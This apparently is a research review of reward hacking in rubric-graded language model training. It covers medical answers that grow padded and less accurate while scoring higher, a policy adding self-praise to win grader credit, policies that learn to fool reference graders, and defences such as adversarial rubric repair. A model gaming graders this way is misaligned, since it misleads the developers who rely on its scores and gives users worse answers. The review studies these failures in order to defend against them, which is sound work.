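The reference graders are language models too, so their verdicts may also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain. They measured agreement using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and failures; a score of 100 means perfect agreement. The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both domains, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

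This supports the distinction between the weak grader and the strong one. But it doesn't show that the panel is more accurate than the strong grader, which agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did. So some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that the panel rejected under GPT-OSS-120B may have been correct. The large rise under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain this way.

Frontier models can also be too strict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that met its criterion. The answer described a filter for copied code, but Opus rejected it for not calling the filter a necessary safeguard, which the rubric didn't require. The exploitation rate offers some protection against such errors because all three panel models must reject the criterion. Yang and colleagues' over-crediting measure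 offers less because it depends on Sonnet alone.

The expert comparison used responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which Mahmoud and colleagues had trained against these graders. A grader that agrees with experts on ordinary responses may do worse on responses that training has shaped to win credit. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which policies trained with graders that reason before judging also learned to fool the reference grader. One had an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. The training score and the reference score would then rise together, so the gap between them would not reveal the failure.

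## What theory predicts for qualities that no criterion measures

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can mark only what the rubric lists. Economists have long studied the same problem in pay schemes, because employers can often measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression.

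### Bonuses for the tested part of a job

In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. The school gains B(t₁, t₂) and the teacher bears a private cost C(t₁, t₂). The tests measure only the effort on basic skills, with a random error ε:

x = t₁ + ε

Pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. To a teacher who dislikes uncertain income, this arrangement is worth

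αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

where r is the strength of that dislike and σ² is the variance of the error. The teacher increases each kind of effort until the cost of a little more equals the extra pay. That extra pay is α for basic skills and zero for higher-order thinking.

The salary only divides the gains between school and teacher, so the best bonus is the one that maximises their joint gain, B − C − ½rα²σ². It satisfies

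α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the cost of extra effort on each task rises as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the cost of extra effort on the other. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, and the teacher cuts t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ units for each additional unit of t₁. The numerator subtracts the value of that lost effort. The denominator reduces the bonus further if the tests are noisy.

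As an example, suppose the tests are exact and C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂. The last two terms mean that the teacher enjoys teaching up to a point and does that much without a bonus.

| Bonus rate | Effort on basic skills | Effort on higher-order thinking | Joint gain if both are equally valuable | Joint gain if higher-order thinking is worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
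| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A bonus increases total effort, as its supporters say, but it also shifts effort from higher-order thinking to the tested skills, as its critics say. If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, a moderate bonus is best. If higher-order thinking is worth twice as much, the formula gives α = 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the school should pay a flat salary even though its tests are perfectly accurate.

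Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case where flat pay is best even though the employer can measure some of the tasks. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. They assume that the builder's cost depends only on total attention, that the builder willingly supplies some attention without a bonus, and that careless work is worthless. Any bonus for speed then draws all attention away from detail. This may explain why such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, but rare in home remodelling. Another possible reason Holmstrom and Milgrom give is that homeowners often change the design midway.

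A language model has no salary and doesn't get tired, so only part of this applies to it. But changing its responses to improve one quality can still worsen another. The counterpart of flat pay is to leave a criterion out of the reward and rely on what the model has already learned. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, so that one worker gets the easily measured tasks and strong bonuses while another does the rest. They acknowledge that a firm can't always separate the quantity of output from its quality, and the accuracy and clarity of an answer are just as hard to separate.

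Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the model to AI training. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which affect its reward. If w is a quality's true value and r its weight in the reward, the system acts as if the quality were worth

λr + (1 − λ)w if the reward covers it, and (1 − λ)w if not.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward drives behaviour instead of the developer's real aims. Wang and Huang prove that every unscored quality gets less effort than it should, as long as the best division of effort gives some to each quality.

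They also claim that a scored quality gets too much effort whenever r is greater than w, but this doesn't follow, because a quality's share of effort depends on how its weight compares with the others. Suppose three qualities each have a true value of 1, each yields the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 0.5. If the reward weights are 5, 1.2 and 0, the system acts on weights of 3, 1.1 and 0.5. The second quality then gets 12% of the effort instead of a third, even though its reward weight exceeds its true value.

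### A reward that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad the result can get if a system keeps optimising an incomplete reward. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places their work in the same principal-agent tradition as the teacher example. Their model describes each state of the world by L attributes that a person values. The true value U increases with every attribute, as does a function C that represents the use of limited resources, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, and the system increases the proxy as far as possible.

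Their first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a scored one, and get a higher proxy reward.

A low level of one attribute does not necessarily make true value low, so the second theorem adds a condition. For every level of value u, the possible states worth at least u must form a compact set, meaning here that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state stays possible and worth at least u. Under this condition, for every u, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy by any method eventually brings true value down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a system can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy while true value keeps returning to some fixed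 level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a simpler test based on sensitivity, the value gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The set is compact if sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, if U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and if raising any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit.

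### An answer with nine paragraphs

A small example shows why an incomplete reward can look reliable at first. A hypothetical medical answer has room for nine paragraphs, which the policy divides among recommendations (a), explanations (b) and warnings (c). The answer's true value is √a + √b + √c, so each extra paragraph of one kind adds less than the one before. The rubric has no criterion for warnings, so the proxy is √a + √b.

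| Paragraphs (a, b, c) | Proxy | True value | Sensitivity of a and b | Sensitivity of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0.24 | unlimited |

The answer starts with too many warnings, so the first changes improve it. Beyond (3, 3, 3), each warning the policy removes is worth more than what replaces it, but the proxy keeps rising. True value falls back to its starting level when about 1.3 paragraphs of warnings remain. The proxy and the true value rank the second and fourth rows in opposite orders, which makes the proxy hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

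The final state has no warnings, as the first theorem predicts. The unlimited loss in the second theorem does not occur, because an answer can't contain fewer than zero warnings, and true value falls only 16% below its starting level. If true value were the sum of the logarithms instead, it would fall without limit as the warnings disappeared. So the theorems predict that the policy will neglect what the rubric omits, but the damage depends on how much value an answer keeps without it.

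### When the prediction weakens

In both models, the harm comes from competition between qualities. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus for basic skills increases the teaching of both. If C₁₂ = −0.5 in the numerical example and the two qualities are equally valuable, the best bonus rises to 1.5, which is more than basic skills are worth by themselves.

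Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this kind of support by assuming that every attribute uses up resources and that reducing one always makes room for another. But suppose the medical answer needs one paragraph of warnings for every four paragraphs of recommendations and explanations, because the grader rejects advice without the necessary cautions. The policy then ends at (3.6, 3.6, 1.8), with a true value of 5.14. This is slightly below the best possible value but above the starting point, even though the rubric never scores warnings directly. Wang and Huang accept that an unscored quality can benefit from effort on a related scored one, but they expect some neglect to remain unless the two are perfectly correlated.

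The prediction also weakens when no shared limit, such as length, forces qualities to compete. A policy that may write twelve paragraphs can add three of recommendations without removing any warnings. The medical answers in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues grew to several times their original length, so lack of space is unlikely to explain why judges without a rubric liked them less. Qualities can still compete in other ways, because each added claim may be false and a long answer may make its most important warning easy to miss. A developer therefore needs to know what a policy gives up when it raises a score, and can't learn this from the theorems.

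### Stopping, holding still and changing the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that can keep every omitted attribute at its original level. If the proxy measures true value with those attributes held fixed, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the medical example, holding warnings at five paragraphs prevents the later decline but also the early improvement, because the remaining four paragraphs are already divided in the best way, two each. They also note that it is hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

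The theory also covers the case where a person can change the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. But if the system reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for scored ones, a proxy that covers the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement for small changes. In the medical example, recommendations and explanations are the right pair to reward at (2, 2, 5), but by (3, 3, 3) the developer has to stop or change the rubric.

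The two remedies work best together. At each interval, the proxy covers only the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the system holds the others fixed. From (2, 2, 5), the state could move to (3.5, 2, 3.5), then (3.5, 2.75, 2.75), and gradually to (3, 3, 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure reaches the best state if the earlier conditions hold, U is concave and C is convex. But to choose the attributes, the developer must know how valuable each one is at the moment, including those that the rubric omits. The developer also has to react quickly. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run, accuracy fell by almost two thirds in five training steps.

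Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general version of the early gain. Their baseline is the best policy that a designer could choose without information about the environment or the true reward. If some of these baseline policies turn out better than others, there is a proxy that conveys very little about the true reward but still improves on the baseline if the system optimises it only weakly. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It establishes that a suitable amount of optimisation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. In the medical example, the proxy keeps rising as the system passes the best state, so the developer would need a separate measure of true value to know to stop there.

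### When another criterion helps

The obvious fix is to add the missing criterion. If the rubric scores warnings as √c, the proxy equals the true value and the policy ends at (3, 3, 3). Adding a criterion can help even if the rubric remains incomplete. Suppose plain language is a fourth quality that needs a share of the same nine units and adds the square root of that share to the true value. If the policy fully optimises the rubric, true value ends at 4.24 with two scored qualities, 5.20 with three and 6.00 with all four.

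A new criterion can also make it safer to reward the others. In the teacher example, the only way to protect higher-order thinking was to lower the bonus for basic skills. If the school could measure higher-order thinking too, it could reward both. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general rule is that the incentive for any one task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure.

These gains require the new criterion to measure something the rubric doesn't already cover. If the developer instead adds a second criterion for recommendations, the proxy becomes 2√a + √b. The policy ends at (7.2, 1.8, 0), and true value drops from 4.24 to 4.02.

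A superficial criterion can do more damage than having no criterion. Suppose the new item rewards any text that looks like a warning, while only accurate and specific warnings have real value. If generic warnings take up as much space as useful ones, the policy writes three paragraphs each of recommendations, explanations and generic warnings. The true value is then 3.46, below the 4.24 it reached with no criterion for warnings, because a third of the answer now consists of warnings that earn reward but have no real value.

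Noise is another limit. According to *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies*, an employer with enough informative measures can combine them so that workers divide their effort correctly. But this combination is best only if it gives the most precise evaluation. In a rubric, the right balance between qualities might require a large weight on a criterion that the grader marks almost at random.

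The number of qualities can also grow faster than the rubric. Wang and Huang consider systems that use several software tools, where a developer has to check each tool and how pairs of tools work together. If a fifth of all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 19 qualities to check, and 40 tools create at least 196. With one criterion per tool, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers falls from 53% to 20%. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes more severe without bound, but their proof concerns only this share. The additional qualities may matter little, or improve along with the scored ones.

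They also argue that a single overall mark can't solve the problem because it gives the system only one number. But a weighted rubric also produces only one number for training, and Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with an overall mark. A grader that judges the whole answer may detect a missing warning that no criterion covers, although it may also be less consistent.

Marklund and colleagues are more pessimistic about repairing rewards one fault at a time. They agree that a designer can usually fix a failure after finding it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe when a highly capable system optimises it as a fixed reward for outcomes. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe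 outcomes the proxy must identify because most are unattainable. If identifying one safe outcome took 20 bits and each had a one in a thousand chance of being attainable, the total could approach 20,000 bits.

The basic version of this theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A rubric criterion such as "makes no false claims" applies to countless answers, so it gives much more information than a verdict on a single answer. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that the requirement could still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Their result is therefore a stronger warning for a system that acts freely in the world than for a model that writes one medical answer at a time.

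## Medical answers that meet more criteria and are worse

With the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the training reward and the reference graders' reward rose together. To test whether the answers had also become better overall, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts. The same three frontier models judged the pairs of answers with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

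Leniency in the training grader can't explain this reversal, because the reference graders applied the rubric themselves. On 432 prompts, a majority of the judges chose a clear winner both with and without the rubric. The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, and the opposite happened on 8.

Without a rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall rating. They saw every pair in both orders. The table shows averages over the three judges.

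| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained policy's answers scored higher on completeness but lower overall with every judge. The overall score fell least with Claude Opus 4.6, by 0.74 points, and most with Gemini 3 Pro, by 1.39.

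The overall rating fell in all four main runs. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. The 0.95 differs slightly from the 1.02 in the table, probably because GPT-5.4 was the only judge for this comparison. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The science policy trained with the strong grader came closest to parity, winning only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model. Using the strong grader reduced the loss by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science.

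### Rewards for what an answer contains

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rest of the damage comes from the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Absence-based criteria penalise faults, such as false statements. The table shows each kind's share of the total weight and the percentage of that share the answers earned before and after training.

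| Kind of criterion | Example | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| List | Names at least three symptoms | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Specific claim | States how pregnancy changes plasma volume | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Safety advice | Recommends seeing a healthcare provider | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Style | Uses language that a layperson understands | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
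| **All presence-based** | | **90.2** | **27.6** | **42.5** |
| Correctness | Makes no medically incorrect statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Constraint | Invents no eligibility criteria | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence-based** | | **8.6** | **51.6** | **49.6** |

The imbalance is understandable because an expert can list what a good answer should include, but not every way an answer can be false, padded or beside the point. A criterion with a negative weight can also reward presence. The only one in the bicarbonate rubric penalises an answer for failing to mention a risk.

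Scores on the safety advice criteria improved the most, and a stock sentence at the end of an answer is often enough to meet these criteria. Overall, gains on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points to the average reward, while losses on absence-based criteria subtracted less than 0.2.

If the existing absence-based criteria had as much weight as the other kind, the trained policy would still score about 6 points higher than the untrained model on these answers. Training under such weights might have produced different answers, but the absence-based criteria in these rubrics seem to miss much of what the judges disliked. Satisfaction of the correctness criteria rose by 2.9 points, although the judges without a rubric found the answers less accurate.

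A pass-or-fail criterion also stops discouraging errors once an answer has failed it. If a rubric gives 3 points for making no incorrect statements, the first false statement loses all 3 points, and the next ten don't lower the score further. The untrained model already missed almost two thirds of the weight on correctness criteria, so in many cases more errors could not lower its score on them.

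### More claims, more false claims

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the factual claims in answers to 200 of the prompts at eight points in training. Both the total number of claims and the number of false claims rose.

They then tested how these changes relate to rubric scores. For each prompt, they subtracted each measure's average over the eight checkpoints and correlated the differences. Correlating the raw values would be misleading, because hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors.

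| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

As answers met more presence-based criteria, they contained more false claims, but a given claim was no more likely to be false (last row). The policy apparently became less accurate by saying more. This is worse for a patient who might act on any one of the claims, but a physician who can recognise the errors might accept them in return for a more complete answer.

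These figures don't establish that presence-based criteria caused the change. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences in difficulty but not a shared trend over time. Rubric scores, length and false claims all rose during training, so they would correlate even if none of them affected the others. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational and name experiments that could test the cause, such as changing the category weights or adding criteria for particular faults. They ran each configuration only once. The direction of the result is fairly secure because it was the same across four runs and three judges, but its size could differ in another run.

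Mahmoud and colleagues found a smaller decline on HealthBench, where the same medical policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points and its completeness rose by 0.84. They consider this consistent with the more balanced HealthBench rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave the overall ratings didn't see them. The balance therefore can't explain the smaller loss of quality, though it could explain a smaller gain in rubric score. Length is a more likely reason, since answers to HealthBench prompts grew only 1.7-fold.

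Even without a rubric, judges have preferences, and the instructions shaped them here. Padded answers score lower on two of the five qualities, conciseness and relevance. Factual correctness is scored by the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four. An answer that triples in length therefore loses points even if its error rate stays the same. Under the instructions, judges must also score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. These are sensible standards for medical advice, but other instructions might have produced a smaller gap. The medical and science experts in the study marked individual criteria and did not compare whole answers, so it is unknown how many doctors or patients would share the judges' preference.

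### Criteria for known faults

The obvious fix is to add criteria for the faults that a rubric misses. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvancedIF* while training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow long, complicated instructions. In their early experiments, the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the grader gave it credit for them. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires that the last sentence not be cut off.

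Their reward is 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so each new criterion works as a veto.

He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem, and that when they removed the criteria, the policy again tended to produce self-praise or overlong responses. They support this with an example but give no counts. They also trained the grader on human verdicts, which raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. They credit this grader with reducing hacking too, and without counts it is hard to separate its effect from that of the two criteria.

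The evidence for the all-or-nothing reward is also less clear than it looks. On the paper's own benchmark, Maverick met every criterion for 51.4% of prompts before training, 58.1% after training with that reward, and 53.6% after training with a reward for the share of criteria met. But the benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. The paper gives an average of 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, although the scores it lists for the three parts of the benchmark average 52.8%. If the lower figure is correct, the mix did worse than either reward alone.

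One sentence can describe self-praise because it looks much the same on every prompt, but false medical claims vary from prompt to prompt. A general criterion against false claims covers every case in principle, but the grader has to check each claim without a reference answer, which is much harder than checking whether a required fact appears.

### Criteria from the policy's current answers

Developers can't list every fault in advance, but they can look for new ones while the policy trains. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, automate this search. At every training step, their method extends the rubric for each prompt:

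1. The current policy and a control model each write eight responses. The control is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns useful differences into new criteria with weights and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The grader scores the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together.

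In one of their examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this and earn full marks. One usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds a correct but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. The original rubric can't distinguish the two responses, but comparing them can reveal this difference.

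Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of pass-or-fail criteria and that the rubric contains some of them with the right weights. Then

distance between the true update and the rubric's update ≤ S × (|w₁| + … + |wₘ|)

where w₁ to wₘ are the weights of the missing criteria and S depends only on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight removes its term and lowers the bound. But a lower bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, because the effects of two missing criteria may have cancelled out. The result also assumes perfect grading, and it doesn't cover a new criterion that was never part of the true reward.

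They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general and scientific prompts with human-written rubrics. Compared with training on those rubrics alone, the method improved scores by up to 8% on several benchmarks and on their own test prompts. The test rubrics contained none of the criteria the method added, so the gain isn't just a result of testing on those criteria.

The method can only find differences between the responses it compares, so it misses a false claim that both the policy and the control make. When the control is the policy from the previous step, a fault that grows slowly may also be too small to notice, although Rezaei and colleagues found that this control worked about as well as the untrained policy. The instructions to o3-mini are another limit, because they ask for a positive weight on every new criterion. o3-mini can still word a fault as something to avoid, but the instructions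 don't require it to correct the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Organisation was among the main themes of the new criteria, and in the dropout experiments the policy appeared to exploit generic criteria of that kind.

*DR Tulu* (2025) also uses rubrics that evolve during training, for a research assistant that searches the web and cites its sources.

### Finer distinctions among the best answers

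A rubric may separate bad answers from good ones and still fail to separate good answers from excellent ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring answers do most of the damage. They start from the ideal result of training with a drift penalty of weight β, which multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the proxy reward. Suppose the true quality of the original policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so are their proxy rewards. The average true quality after training is then

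∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of responses with proxy reward u. The exponential makes high values of u count far more than low ones.

With β = 0.1, a perfect proxy gives an average quality of 0.90. If the proxy ranks the best 30% of responses in reverse order, the average drops to 0.78. Reversing the worst 30% instead lowers the average by less than 0.001, because the trained policy almost never writes those responses. Errors in ranking the best responses do more harm when the drift penalty is weaker. As β approaches zero, they reduce average quality towards 0.70, even though the proxy reward keeps rising.

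The formula can't account for rubrics that give equally good answers very different scores, because it treats the proxy as a function of true quality. A rubric that counts facts and ignores padding can fail in this way.

To make rubrics better at distinguishing among the best answers, Zhang and colleagues collect answers from models stronger than the policy. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric, which they use to score all the answers and pick the top two. GPT-4.1 then looks for what distinguishes those two and refines the rubric, and they can repeat this over several rounds. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms were tied until the new rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one of the answers mentioned that imaging.

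They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubrics used in training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
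| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the answers for the win rate. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that differences between two judges' preferences would not affect the comparison, but it means the win rate can't reveal flaws that GPT-4.1 misses. HealthBench is a more independent check, but it is also a rubric, and most of its criteria check whether something is present in the answer.

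In longer runs with the first rubrics, both measures peaked early and then fell rapidly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and they still ranked strong answers poorly. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the first rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time and the refined ones at most 49.2%, with ties counted as errors. The rubrics refined with several models scored slightly lower, at 47.9%, yet gave the best training results, so accuracy in ranking strong answers isn't the only thing that matters for training.

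The method mainly adds requirements for what an answer must contain. In the medical rubrics, the most common refinement was to demand explicit statements or justifications, and only 6.6% of refinements introduced penalties. Penalties were more common in comparisons of the weaker model's answers. This suggests that the method can miss mistakes that a 7- or 8-billion-parameter policy learns to make. Strong models seldom make those mistakes, so comparing their best answers gives little reason to write criteria against such errors.

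### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for exploitable gaps directly. Their method, RubricArmor, uses several language model agents and runs before training:

1. An attacker writes a response that should satisfy the rubric despite a serious defect.
2. The grader checks that the response earns full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
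3. A repair agent revises the rubric.
4. The method accepts the revision if the bad response no longer earns full marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three consecutive rounds produce no accepted revision. In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, and the revised one also checks its location.

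The first test measured how accurately the rubrics picked the response known to be better in a pair. Accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote directly, 74.0% for the method of Zhang and colleagues, and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The attacker has to write responses with a deliberate defect, because accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote responses without a deliberate one. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so most of the gain came from better criteria, not more of them.

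They then trained three small policies on 2,000 user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method of Zhang and colleagues had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test of chat responses (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9% after a correction for length. Yang, Zhang and colleagues fairly describe these results as indirect evidence of less hacking, because the final scores can't show whether the training reward and the quality of the responses drifted apart.

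RubricArmor searches only for bad responses that earn full marks. But a policy can benefit from a gap in the rubric by scoring above its group's average, even without full marks. The medical policy in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues ended with less than half of the available rubric weight, and its answers still got worse. With about 26 criteria per rubric, an attacker might fail to find a bad response that earns full marks, while the policy raises its score by adding one dubious fact after another.

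The repairs also depend on the judge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the judge wrongly confirms a defect, the mistake can end up in the rubric. A check on the location of Paris doesn't catch a false statement about its population, so a policy may only have to make a different mistake to pass the check.

### Revising the rubric during training

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) combine changes to the rubric with stricter grading. They start from cases where a grader gives credit for something the response doesn't contain. In one case, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it credit.

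To measure how often graders give undeserved credit, researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. This grading error is more likely when a criterion is vague, such as "considers the patient's location" rather than "asks for the patient's location".

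Their method scores each criterion three times: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest score counts. The rubric reward is then

R = min(C, U) × (1 + Q)/2

where C is the weighted score on the criteria, U is how well evidence supports the response's claims as a whole, and Q is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. U and Q address the very qualities that suffered in the medical answers. An unsupported claim can now lower the reward even if no criterion mentions it, and padding can cost up to half the reward. The penalty for padding still allows some compensation, though. With full support, a badly padded answer with C = 0.8 and Q = 0.5 earns 0.60, while a focused one with C = 0.5 and Q = 1 earns 0.50.

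Another reward comes from a small model that must answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response. Each prompt also has a second version with one fact changed, such as the patient's age, so a stock answer is unlikely to satisfy the rubrics for both versions.

At the end of each training stage, the method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, but limits the weights so that a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one. It also rewrites unclear criteria. It accepts a new wording only if the grader then agrees more closely with a panel of reference graders on separate responses and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

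The table compares the method with ordinary GRPO on fixed rubrics and with the best of three newer GRPO variants. PubMedQA consists of research questions answered with yes, no or maybe, so its accuracy doesn't depend on a rubric. The HealthBench-Hard columns give only the accuracy score.

| Training | PubMedQA, Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA, Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-8B |
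|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| GRPO | 72.4 | 70.0 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Best GRPO variant | 76.6 | 76.6 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 76.8 | 13.0 | 10.3 |

MetaRubric clearly beats ordinary GRPO, but changing only the training algorithm brought most of the same improvement. Each number comes from one run, so the small differences between the last two rows may be due to chance.

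Fan and Yoon also tested a version that kept the stricter grading but froze the rubric's wording and weights. Qwen3-4B then scored about 9.9 on HealthBench-Hard, slightly below ordinary GRPO, so the stricter grading brought no visible gain by itself. They never removed the factor for relevance, coherence and concision, so its effect is unknown. They also don't report whether answers became shorter or contained fewer false claims.

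They then trained a new policy with the final rubric held fixed. It scored only 9.0, again below ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. They suggest the revisions helped because each matched the errors the policy was making at that stage. If so, a developer can't run the method once and reuse the improved rubric for another model.

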